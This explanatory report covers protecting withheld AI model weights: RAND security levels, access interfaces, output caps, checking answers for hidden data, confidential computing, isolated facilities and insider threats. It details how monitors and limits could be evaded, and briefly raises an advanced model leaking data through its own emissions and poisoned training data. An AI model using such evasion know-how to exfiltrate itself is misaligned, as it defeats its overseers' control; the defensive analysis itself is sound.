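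At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must formally approve each instance of copying the full weights and specify how many copies they are allowing. Every copy must stay inside the access control system. The developer would have to stop using any release pipeline that publishes weights on a set date, at least for this model.

An open-weight developer could publish a withheld model by accident, so the account that uploads models to a hub should have no access to the store that holds the withheld weights. If the developer later decides to release the model, someone has to move the file across deliberately, with the same approvals as any other copy.

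RAND also includes decoys at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses. Opening the copy sets off an alarm. Many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective, so they are at best an inexpensive addition to other controls.

### Three ways to use weights without copying them

Researchers still need to work with a withheld model, if only to find out how dangerous it is. SL3 removes their direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Instead, all access must go through a permitted interface. RAND proposes three kinds of interface, but security teams can reject these or add others.

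The security team reviews and approves a short list of functions and blocks everything else. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns either the model's next tokens or its scores for possible tokens. For further training, RAND suggests two more functions, open only to trusted researchers. One takes the numerical form of an input, runs it through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients, which describe how the final layer's output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input. A researcher can use these functions as parts of a training process without seeing the weights in between.

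Reviewers need to consider what a million calls to each function would reveal, not just one. A function that returns a single weight on request would pass a check for copying the file, but someone could call it until they had all the weights. RAND gives a similar warning about letting researchers freely define what the model should calculate and return.

**Arbitrary code with capped output.** Researchers may run any code they like inside a secure server. They upload code and data over one connection, which returns nothing. Results leave over a second connection that is limited to a low rate, 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour in RAND's example. A researcher's program can read every weight on the server, so the protection comes entirely from the time it would take to get the weights out.

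**An isolated room.** Researchers can also work with the weights freely, with unlimited output, on a computer or network connected to nothing else. The developer disables USB, Bluetooth and every other external link, and checks that nobody carries electronic devices in or out of the room. This relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much of such a large file. RAND considers the approach promising for the most flexible work, but costly and hard to expand, and expects it to become harder to rule out hidden devices.

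Reviewed functions are enough for most safety tests, which consist of asking the model questions. Capped output works for experiments with small results, such as a table of scores. The isolated room is for researchers who need to examine the model's internals closely.

### Who gets in, and which tools stop working

SL3 limits how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code with capped output, up to 50 may use the isolated room with direct access, and up to 20 may make copies of the weights. The developer must also screen everyone with access as part of its insider threat programme. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

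These caps may do little at a small laboratory, since one with 80 researchers could give all of them access to capped output and stay within the limit. The requirement that each person have a concrete need is more demanding, and a developer that normally publishes its models may never have had to ask who needs them. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that good interfaces reduce the conflict, because people who can't copy the weights are less of a risk.

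At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the interface code, and nobody may be able to force a change through alone. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, which can cause long delays. SL4 adds a waiting period (for example, 24 hours) for changes to the interface code, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

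These controls mainly hinder research software. RAND says that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, satisfy none of the three interfaces because they give full access to the weights. They normally load the model into the researcher's own session. The same code could run inside a capped server or an isolated room, but SL3 also calls for using as little outside code as possible near the weights, and only code that is well established and highly trusted. Typical research software depends on many open-source packages, which someone would have to review or remove.

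A cap on output also changes how researchers work. If a model represents each token inside a layer as 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, the record for one token takes up about 16 KB, and a limit of 400 KB an hour would let out only 24 records an hour. Interpretability researchers often want millions, so they would have to do the analysis on the server and take away only the conclusions. That makes it harder to notice something unexpected in the raw data.

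### How much data may leave

An output cap protects a large weight file better than a small one. At 4 bits per parameter (individual weight), a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 525 gigabytes (GB), and one with 30 billion takes up 15 GB. A connection capped at 400 KB an hour can carry 3.5 GB in a year, which is 0.7 per cent of the large model but 23 per cent of the small one.

RAND recommends adding a safety margin to the 4-bit assumption by treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. One reason is that many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only some of them, perhaps a quarter of the weights. Another is that better compression methods may be found. Applying the tenfold discount to the 4-bit sizes leaves 52.5 GB and 1.5 GB. This margin is not excessive, because Brown and colleagues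 found that an attacker could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss, while 4-bit compression typically shrinks them only fourfold.

This is what RAND's fixed limits would let out in a year if somebody used all of the allowance to steal weights:

| Limit | Data a year | Large model, 525 GB | Large, tenfold discount | Small model, 15 GB | Small, tenfold discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
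| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.7% | 7% | 23% | 2.3 copies |
| One researcher's quota, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 2.3% | 23% | 80% | 8 copies |
| 50 such quotas | 600 GB | 1.1 copies | 11 copies | 40 copies | 400 copies |
| SL5's limit, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 1.1 copies | 11 copies | 40 copies | 400 copies |

RAND's examples for SL3 are inconsistent. RAND says that total output should stay below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights a year. It then suggests that approved researchers might each get 1 GB a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Those accounts could together take out 600 GB a year, more than a hundred times the 1 per cent figure for the large model. An attacker would need to control all 50 to take that much, but even one account's yearly allowance exceeds 1 per cent of either model. A developer should set the total first and divide it among the researchers. For the large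 model, 1 per cent a year shared by 50 people is about 9 megabytes (MB) a month each.

A researcher who only wants to read results as text would hardly notice the limit of 400 KB an hour. RAND reasons that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits a second, and the limit allows about 890.

SL4 sets its limit as a share of the weights, for example 5 per cent a year. That looks weaker than SL3's 1 per cent, but SL3's figure covers only researchers who run their own code, while SL4's covers every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. Hardware has to enforce it. Expressed as a daily allowance, the two percentages come to:

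| Limit | Large model | Large, tenfold discount | Small model | Small, tenfold discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 example, 1% a year | 14 MB | 1.4 MB | 410 KB | 41 KB |
| SL4 example, 5% a year | 72 MB | 7.2 MB | 2.1 MB | 205 KB |

A page of plain text is about 3 KB. Even with the discount, SL4 would allow about 2,400 pages a day from the large model, which is plenty for a team of testers. The small model would get fewer than 70 pages a day, or about 14 under SL3's percentage, so a percentage limit protects a small model only by making it nearly unusable.

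SL5 allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network. The limit covers everything that leaves, including on disks and paper, except weights carried in a special secure device. At that rate the large model could leave in ten and a half months and the small one in nine days. The cap is only a secondary safeguard at SL5, where several people must approve each transfer, transfers are rare, and the storage devices must hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, or 150 MB for the small model. A developer that adopted the 50 GB cap without the approvals would have almost no protection.

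### What earlier releases have given away

An open-weight developer has usually already published its model architecture and the code to run it, so a thief could use a stolen withheld model of the same design almost immediately.

Attackers can also study a developer's public code for weaknesses at leisure. A developer that runs its withheld model on the software it publishes might do better to build a smaller private version with only the features that the permitted interfaces need.

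A more serious problem arises if the developer made the withheld model by lightly training a base model that anyone can download. A thief then needs to steal only the difference between the two models' weights, which may be far smaller than the full weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method, produces an update much smaller than the weights it modifies. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the developer leaves each original table of weights unchanged and learns an update to it. If the table has *d* rows and *k* columns, the update is the product of two tables, one with *d* rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The update therefore takes *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 and an *r* of 16, that is about 262,000 numbers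 instead of 67 million, or 0.4 per cent.

If the same proportion held throughout the model, the difference would come to about 2 GB for the large model and 60 MB for the small one at 4 bits per number. Under the 400 KB limit, copying out the first would take seven months and the second six days. These estimates are inferred from how LoRA works, since Rinberg and colleagues used the method to compress text and did not study stolen weights. They also apply only to light training. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and it is less clear how small the difference would then be. After long further training, the difference may not be small, but the developer should still assume that it is worth protecting as fully as the whole model.

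A developer with a published base model should therefore set its output limits according to the size of the difference between the withheld weights and the published ones. It should also include LoRA files in the inventory. Researchers may treat them as ordinary working files, but here a file small enough to email contains the entire difference between the two models. Merging that file into the full weights and deleting the original leaves one less file to mislay. It doesn't make the difference any harder to smuggle out, because anyone who could read the merged weights could compare them with the public base and extract it.

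One security advantage of the published base model is that fewer people need access to the withheld model, and they need it for less time. The two models have the same architecture, so researchers can develop and debug their experiments on the published one with any tools they like and use the withheld one only for the final run.

### The dispute over output limits

RAND reports "heated debate" among its experts over output limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful form of prevention that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

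A limit has the advantage of working even if nobody recognises the attacker. An employee who has taken a bribe, a criminal with a stolen password and a spy with an unknown software flaw all face the same slow connection. Weights are also much larger than most secrets. A customer list or a design document could pass quickly through a limit of 400 KB an hour, but half a terabyte of weights could not.

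Compression, partial copies and published base models can all shrink the file a thief needs to steal, which is a reason to doubt that limits on network traffic work. Such limits also do not stop someone from walking out with a disk. RAND itself says the approach may become untenable if much smaller models become dangerous.

The objection about cost is strongest for companies with a public service. A popular model can produce hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day, over a thousand times what SL4's 5 per cent would allow for the large model. A withheld model has no public users, so its developer can accept an output limit that would make a commercial API unviable. The limit would still hinder interpretability researchers, but the developer can have them work in the isolated room.

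Better compression of the model's answers would let the developer set a lower limit on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues found that asking a model to restate its answer briefly, and then compressing the text with the help of another language model, shrank the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size. The receiving side needs a language model to unpack the text, and an open-weight developer has plenty that it doesn't need to protect.

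In a more radical method, a small model outside the server drafts an answer, sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its reasoning, and revises the answer using the replies. Only those ten replies leave the server, at one bit each. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. But much of the gain seems to come from letting the small model revise its answer. When it answered its own questions, it closed 19 per cent of the gap on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 per cent with the large model's help, and it did slightly better alone on competition mathematics. Short restatements look more dependable for now.

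Both camps are partly right. For a withheld model, the usefulness of a limit on outbound data depends mostly on how much data a thief would need. If the model has a trillion parameters and no published base, a limit adds little burden and could delay a theft for years. If it has 30 billion parameters, or differs only slightly from a public model, a limit would gain only a few days, so the developer should rely on reviewed functions and the isolated room.

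### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer may still want to give partners or its own staff regular use of the model. If it does, an intruder who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by checking that the answers are what the model would have produced.

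A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same model, the same request and the same seed should give nearly the same answer. Small rounding differences between runs mean that it isn't always identical, but in the experiments only about 2 per cent of tokens were in any doubt. Somebody hiding data in the text has to change tokens, and the changes show up in the comparison. The system works in three steps:

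1. The server that passes answers to users records every request, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and reprocesses them with a trusted copy of the model. It scores each token by how likely an honest run with that seed would have been to produce it.
3. The security team investigates when too many tokens score badly.

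Checking is cheaper than generating, because the second server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

The method also limits how much an intruder could send undetected. To avoid detection, the intruder can only choose among the tokens the checker would accept at each point in the text. A single acceptable token conveys nothing, a choice between two can carry one bit, and in general a choice among *n* can carry log₂ *n* bits. The sum of these over an answer is the most that anyone could hide in it without setting off the check.

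Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chat requests. On the largest, an intruder trying to stay hidden could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the outgoing text, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That makes a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, where a service sends out a terabyte a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

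Those figures come from ordinary requests. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find requests that leave more tokens in doubt. They also assume that the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, that nobody can predict which answers the server will sample, and that the intruder has no other way to get data out, such as through message timing or physical access. They say the system isn't enough on its own, and that it detects hidden messages but doesn't prevent theft. A developer could use it for prevention by holding back each answer until it passes the check. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, and that copy must meet the same storage rules as the others.

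The method suits a withheld model better than a public service, because light traffic makes it practical to check every answer instead of a sample. Suppose a few partners receive 1 GB of text a day from the 30-billion-parameter model. In the worst case, an intruder could use all of that traffic and would have the 15 GB file in about two weeks. If the intruder could use only 0.5 per cent of it, the theft would take about eight years, or ten months with RAND's tenfold discount. If the withheld model is a light fine-tune and the intruder needs only 60 MB, the theft would take 12 days at 0.5 per cent, before the discount.

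## Buildings, networks and hardware at the two highest levels

At SL3, output limits and checks on answers can run as software on ordinary servers. From SL4 up, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware where the weights' security depends on them, because an intelligence service may know of flaws that the makers haven't found. The developer therefore has to build its most important limits into cables, circuits and walls.

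### A protected setup at SL4

SL4 allows weights only in a protected setup, which is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The developer can draw the boundary around a single server or a whole data centre, and may have several setups of different sizes. The rules cover everything that crosses the boundary, including traffic to the developer's own offices.

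A withheld model can run inside a small security boundary, because a model that only a test team uses might need no more than a few servers in one locked room. A company with a popular product has to enclose thousands of machines.

Guards and electronic systems watch every route to that room at all times, and even two people together cannot enter without further approval. Staff record each entry on paper and electronically. No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks into the room or the area around it.

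The room can't contain anyone else's equipment, have windows that let outsiders see the machines, or share a thin wall with an untrusted space. These rules guard against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which reconstruct data from the electrical and radio signals that equipment gives off. Staff also remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi parts and antennas from the machines and fill the USB ports with epoxy. RAND wants this done even if the room holds no other devices, because it gives an intruder fewer ways to connect one.

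Hardware, such as a slow cable, has to limit how much data can leave. An intruder who takes over a server can switch off a software limit but can't make the cable faster. For the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, SL4's example limit of 5 per cent of the weights a year averages less than 7 kilobits a second, slower than an old telephone modem.

Each connection also passes through a simple device that can't run arbitrary programs, so it can't run a malicious one sent by an attacker. The device accepts requests for the model's answers and, if necessary, for further training. It might be a chip manufactured for this job alone or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer configures for the job.

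The setup sends its logs over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to a separate network with no other connections. An intruder inside the setup could add misleading entries but couldn't delete the true ones already sent. Monitoring software compares all traffic with a short list of known uses and raises an alarm at anything else. This monitoring should be easier for a withheld model than for a public service, because a dozen testers produce far fewer kinds of traffic than a million customers.

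Some of SL4's requirements could not be met when RAND wrote its list in 2024. SL4 calls for an audit of the source code behind all hardware, and RAND described network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. RAND also expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict security review, so a developer would have to do a great deal of work to secure that software or write its own.

Such gaps are one reason to require several independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A slow cable is a good example, since it still limits how fast data can leave after an attacker has defeated the passwords, the encryption and the monitoring.

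### Confidential computing

While a model runs on an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the unencrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed area of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. But in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production, and SL4 required them only "when available". The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 ranked confidential computing fourth among all AI security priorities.

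Thiergart and colleagues describe how it should work on an AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs models:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it measures the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that the host computer can't reach.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the signature. This confirms that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved software, so it sends the encrypted weights.
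4. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights. It encrypts everything again before restoring access.

The technology can serve many purposes, and some ways of using it would leave the weights exposed. RAND therefore sets three conditions. The draft SL5 Standard doesn't go through them one by one, but its comments on Nvidia's Blackwell chips bear on two of them:

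| RAND's condition | What it prevents | Blackwell, according to Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The sealed area resists physical attack | Someone at the machine reading data from the chip or its memory | Not met, because makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for |
| The key to the weights originates in the sealed area and never leaves it | An administrator or supplier using a spare key | No verdict |
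| The sealed area runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers | A program that outputs the weights or their key | Doubtful, because the check on the code depends on the host's central processor (CPU) |

Blackwell's memory isolation also depends on the CPU, which has its own sealed area, so a flaw in the CPU could expose weights on the accelerator. The SL5 Standard calls for the accelerator to enforce its own isolation, even when an attacker fully controls the host. A developer considering a newer chip should ask its maker which processor controls the isolation and whether the design accounts for an attacker with physical access.

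Signed code has a further weakness. A model runs as a long series of small operations, such as copying a block of numbers or multiplying two tables. Each may be harmless and properly signed, but an attacker who controls the host could order them in a sequence that writes out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no defence against this, and suggest two:

- The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way and doesn't rely on the CPU at all.
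- The developer could merge the small operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it may make the developer's own software more complicated.

Confidential computing is therefore a useful addition to an SL4 room but can't replace it. It protects best against an attacker who has taken over the host's software. The room's walls and guards are still needed to keep out anyone who could tamper with the machine physically, because confidential computing is weakest against that kind of attack.

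### Two kinds of isolation at SL5

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a completely isolated network, where people work on site and data leaves rarely, in small amounts and with several people's approval. Armed guards protect it, nobody works on it alone, and staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, hidden transmitters and swapped cables. At SL5 staff must also physically remove or disable parts such as cameras, which at SL4 they may disable in the settings.

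Two of the rules put secrecy ahead of keeping the system running. If the network breaks down, nobody may connect an outside device to repair it, however long the outage lasts. A lost key also can't be recovered, so a developer that loses the key to its only copy loses the model. A company with paying customers would find these rules hard to accept. Losing a withheld model would waste the money spent on training it but wouldn't endanger anyone.

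The other way is to put the weights in sealed devices that can run the model but have no function for outputting the weights. They would resemble hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which organisations keep their most valuable encryption keys. A device would answer requests and allow limited further training, with circuits rather than software enforcing the limits. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches because no person or group could reach the weights except through a few fixed functions, though someone could still misuse those functions.

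RAND knew of no tamper-proof module for weights in 2024, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed one as something to develop. Its designers would have to decide whether one device may copy weights to another, and how to keep the weights synchronized across many chips during training. They would also have to prevent an attacker from using the device to work out the weights from the answers and gradients it returns.

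RAND expects developers to train the model and study its internals on an isolated network, load the weights into sealed devices there, and send out the devices to serve users. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether anyone could keep serving models to users at SL5. That question matters less for a withheld model, because a developer without customers can leave the model on the isolated network and doesn't need sealed devices.

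### Rooms and networks in the draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues designed the draft mainly for a company whose models are close to automating its AI research. Such a company gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the draft's network has no outside users or connections. This makes it a closer fit for a withheld model than RAND's plan for serving customers. Within the network, "weight enclaves" hold the protected weights under stricter rules:

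| | Weight enclave | Rest of the SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Anything that needs the weights: training, running the model, studying its internals | Other research, including experiments that AI models write and run |
| Location | A single facility | Several sites, including city offices |
| Software | Only tested and signed code, with no interactive programming | Unreviewed code may run on confined machines |
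| Connections | Output limited by hardware, no direct link to another enclave | Encrypted links between sites |

Researchers can't run code interactively in an enclave, because all code has to be tested and signed first. The draft suggests that a protected model could save bandwidth by sending out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models elsewhere on the network would carry out. An open-weight developer could use its published models as the weaker models.

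All of this equipment sits in rooms that meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for spaces where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers.

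The walls also block radio signals, and special equipment smooths the power supply, because changes in the current can reveal what a computer is doing. Racks that hold protected models get a second shield, which reduces escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The draft's reasons for these measures include spies with antennas and the possibility that an advanced model could send messages out by varying its own emissions.

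Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. This follows a principle of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Traffic from an enclave that leaves the secure area must also travel through hardened or alarmed conduits. The draft is stricter here than US rules for classified rooms, which require these conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

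A developer outside the United States could follow the published building rules but would have a harder time obtaining encryption devices NSA-certified for government use, which the draft says may be preferable where the US government cooperates. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer approve its rooms but leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance.

### The unsolved problem of training at several sites

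The largest models may need more computing power than one site can supply, but each weight enclave must stay within a single facility. The enclaves can't connect directly to each other, and any transfer above the output limit must be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and they list it among their main open questions.

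In ordinary distributed training, each site processes part of the data and calculates how the weights should change, and the sites combine these changes, called gradients, after every step. For a trillion-parameter model, a full set of gradients at two bytes per number is about 2 terabytes, which fits on a disk. But carrying disks between sites is too slow for ordinary training, because the sites normally exchange gradients many times an hour and a courier might manage one trip a day. The draft offers one admittedly speculative idea, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites exchange gradients by disk once a day.

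The disks would need as much protection as the weights, because someone who copied all of them and already had the starting model could probably reconstruct the finished one. If training started from a published base model, anyone could get the starting model.

The restriction exists because nobody has shown that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The Task Force might relax it if there were evidence that they can. For now, the restriction mainly affects developers that train very large models from scratch. A developer that makes its withheld model by lightly training a published base model can probably do so in one building.

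The draft leaves other technical questions open too:

- **Chips.** Nobody knows whether accelerators with the required security features will be available in time. Manufacturers have to design the features in before production, so a developer can't add them to chips it has already bought.
- **Separation.** An enclave might need its own rack, room or building. It is also unclear how far secure areas can share power, cooling and fire protection with other parts of the site.
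- **Incoming data.** Text or code from outside may contain material that corrupts a model during training or takes control of it during use. The draft requires staff to hold and screen all such data before it enters, but admits that no existing method reliably detects a sophisticated attack.

Screening could be especially difficult for an open-weight developer that relies on public datasets and other people's software.

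### Renting computing power

Many developers train on machines that belong to someone else. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't meet SL4's storage rules, though it thinks a more specialised service might. It doesn't rank the different kinds of rental, but its rules imply roughly this:

| Arrangement | Highest plausible level | Obstacle to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud machines | SL2 | Other customers may use the same machines |
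| Machines for one customer, on a network for sensitive data | SL3 | Other customers' equipment may be in the same room, and the provider's staff and network can reach the machines |
| A separate room with its own guards, hardware and connections | SL4 | No full isolation, government-grade construction or approved suppliers |
| A purpose-built facility, whoever owns it | SL5 in principle | |

The cloud provider's own access is a bigger obstacle than the room. A provider normally manages its machines over its own network and sends technicians to replace broken parts. At SL4, third parties may never enter the protected setup, and every network connection counts towards the output limit. The developer would therefore have to cut off the provider's management network, do its own repairs and destroy failed disks instead of returning them, which would leave it renting little more than a room and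 a power supply.

Cloud companies offer confidential computing to customers who don't want to trust them with their data. It helps protect the data from a provider's administrator who can log in to the host. But it is weakest against physical attacks, which the provider's technicians have the best opportunity to carry out.

### Moving one model out of a rented data centre

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on rented machines that meet SL3. Late in training, tests suggest that the model could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. The developer withholds it and decides to move it to an SL4 room. The plan can fail at each of these steps:

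1. **Training ends.** The finished weights and earlier snapshots are in the provider's storage. If an intruder has already copied a late snapshot, moving the model won't get that copy back.
2. **The developer encrypts the weights for the move.** The encryption program runs on a rented machine, so whoever controls that machine can read the weights first.
3. **The weights travel.** At two bytes per parameter they take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about 27 minutes. If the rented site allows that, a thief could have used the same connection. Disks avoid the network, but someone could copy or lose one on the way.
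4. **The developer clears the rented site.** It can delete the files it knows about but can't inspect the provider's backups. Destroying the encryption keys makes the remaining copies useless only if they were all encrypted and the provider never held the keys.
5. **The new room takes over.** If the developer ordered the room only after seeing the test results, it won't be ready. Running the model on the rented machines in the meantime leaves it at SL3. It would be safer to stop using the model and lock away a single encrypted copy.
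6. **Researchers want to train the model further.** A room with enough machines for testing may have too few for training. If the developer sends the weights back to the rented machines, it loses the benefit of the move.

Most of these problems come from finding out too late that the model is dangerous. A developer that plans to publish its base model can sometimes avoid them by training the base on rented machines, testing and publishing it, and doing the riskier training only in the protected setup. A thief at the rented site would get only a model the developer meant to publish. This doesn't work if the base model is already dangerous, and the protected setup needs enough computing power for the later training.

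The SL5 Standard doesn't allow for such a move, because it requires training to take place in a weight enclave. Nevo has suggested a partial remedy for models found to be dangerous only after training. He proposes that the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy support small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. These facilities would test SL5 technology and could also serve as "emergency" homes for such models. This would solve the problem of the unfinished room but wouldn't secure copies made earlier. The programme is meant to protect American AI, so a developer in France or China couldn't count on it.

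### Whether anyone can reach SL5

Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. He thinks such a data centre is unlikely without government support, because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage. After the pilots, he wants full-scale facilities that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Thiergart also says that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires coordination between industry and government.

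There is less agreement on the date for SL5. The Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues, also writing in 2026, refer to a "five-plus-year timeline", which points to 2031 or later. The Task Force's date is only for having the option of SL5, but it allows just a few months for activation, which is too short to explain the difference.

The later date looks more realistic for the whole design, which depends on chips with features that take years to develop. An isolated network with existing chips could be ready sooner but would rely more on guards and walls. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the SL5 taskforce, writes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

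Some security practitioners doubt that any company would accept the isolation and the limits on suppliers. In their experience, organisations ask for the highest assurance, learn what it requires, and then adopt something weaker that they treat as equivalent. Thiergart partly supports this view, saying that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre and that the strict separation of information usual in government would reduce companies' productivity too much. The draft standard lets staff work from connected city offices, which makes it easier to adopt but adds links that nobody is sure how to secure. RAND's list for SL5 permits some external connections to the "completely isolated network" when they are needed to run the model for users.

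This objection is weaker for a withheld model, because a developer can isolate one model and the few people who work on it without losing customers or changing how the rest of the company operates. The exception is a developer that wants to use the model throughout its own research.

Other critics, and some of RAND's experts, say that SL5 wouldn't stop a leading state even if a company adopted all of it. They argue that people need access to a model that is in use, and a state can spend years targeting those people, their suppliers and their equipment. There is no good public evidence either way, because no SL5 system exists and states keep their successful operations secret. Thiergart claims more modestly that better security would at least make attacks much more expensive.

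If a developer accepts that argument, it can still make the weights harder to steal by using the model less. A single encrypted copy in a vault, with the key divided among several people, has no network connection to attack and no daily users to bribe. Researchers can't study the model while it is in the vault, so the developer has to decide whether their work is worth the risk of taking it out. A developer that never expects to take the model out has little reason to keep the copy.

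## Vetting and monitoring the people with access

Researchers can't study a model that stays locked in storage, and once they take it out, someone has to run it, repair its servers and hold its keys. Output limits and isolated rooms slow these people down, but a few of them must be able to get past each control to do their jobs. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

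### How attackers use staff

RAND describes five attacks that work through people:

| Attack | How it works | A case RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | The attacker pays or persuades an employee, or finds one who already wants to help | Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade |
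| Extortion | The attacker threatens an employee, or the employee's friends or family | Russia allegedly threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless they spied for it |
| Planted candidates | The attacker trains someone who then gets a job at the target | Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed weapons research to the Soviet Union |
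| Pressure on the organisation | An investor, funder or business partner uses its influence to get access | US prosecutors accused Huawei of using normal business with American companies to steal trade secrets |
| Approved access | The organisation's own leaders let the attacker in, often secretly | With a court's permission, the FBI monitored internet use with a wiretapping tool called Carnivore |

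An attacker doesn't have to be a state to bribe or extort employees. RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them, though a state can also threaten people with prison. Planting a job candidate costs much more, but it can give the attacker more reliable and extensive access. States can use agents they trained long before choosing the target, since many companies look for the same qualifications. RAND evidently sees pressure on the organisation itself as mostly a method for states, since it introduces its main defence against it, vetting investors, at SL4.

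An employee can be tricked into betraying the company without realizing it. RAND says a spy can pretend to be anyone and invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs. The spy might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast.

Open-weight developers are easier targets because a spy only has to encourage an employee to release the weights, as the company used to do with every model. The employee may not need a bribe and may see the leak as correcting the company's mistake in withholding the model.

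Spies also create their own means of blackmail by talking someone into a small breach, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report it unless the person keeps helping them. At a laboratory where staff routinely shared unreleased files with friends at universities, an employee could commit that first breach out of habit.

According to RAND, attempts to recruit an insider often begin at a conference, in a bar or online, and may look like an attractive business or academic proposal. Open laboratories send many people to conferences, and the author lists on their papers show who works on what. A developer should therefore keep the names of people with access to a withheld model out of papers and off its website.

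### What each security level demands

At SL2, everyone takes regular mandatory training on passwords, unknown USB devices, attempts to trick them into giving access, and reporting suspicious activity. The security team also sends fake phishing messages and trains the people who fall for them. This helps with careless staff, who account for a large part of insider risk, but not with an employee who wants to take the weights.

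SL3 adds an insider threat programme. The developer runs a background check on every employee, and every six months it extensively screens those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND largely leaves the content of the screening to published guides, including one by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Staff learn to recognise attempts to recruit them, and the security team can stage fake attempts to see whether staff report them. Anyone can report a risk to the leadership, which must investigate it.

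The developer also tells staff that it monitors what they do with the weights, because knowing this may deter misuse. RAND suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, even through negligence, and says that having them sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance. But a threat to prosecute carelessness could lead people to hide their mistakes. At SL2, RAND wants staff to be able to report a lost laptop without blame, and a developer would do well to extend that rule to anyone who promptly reports their own error.

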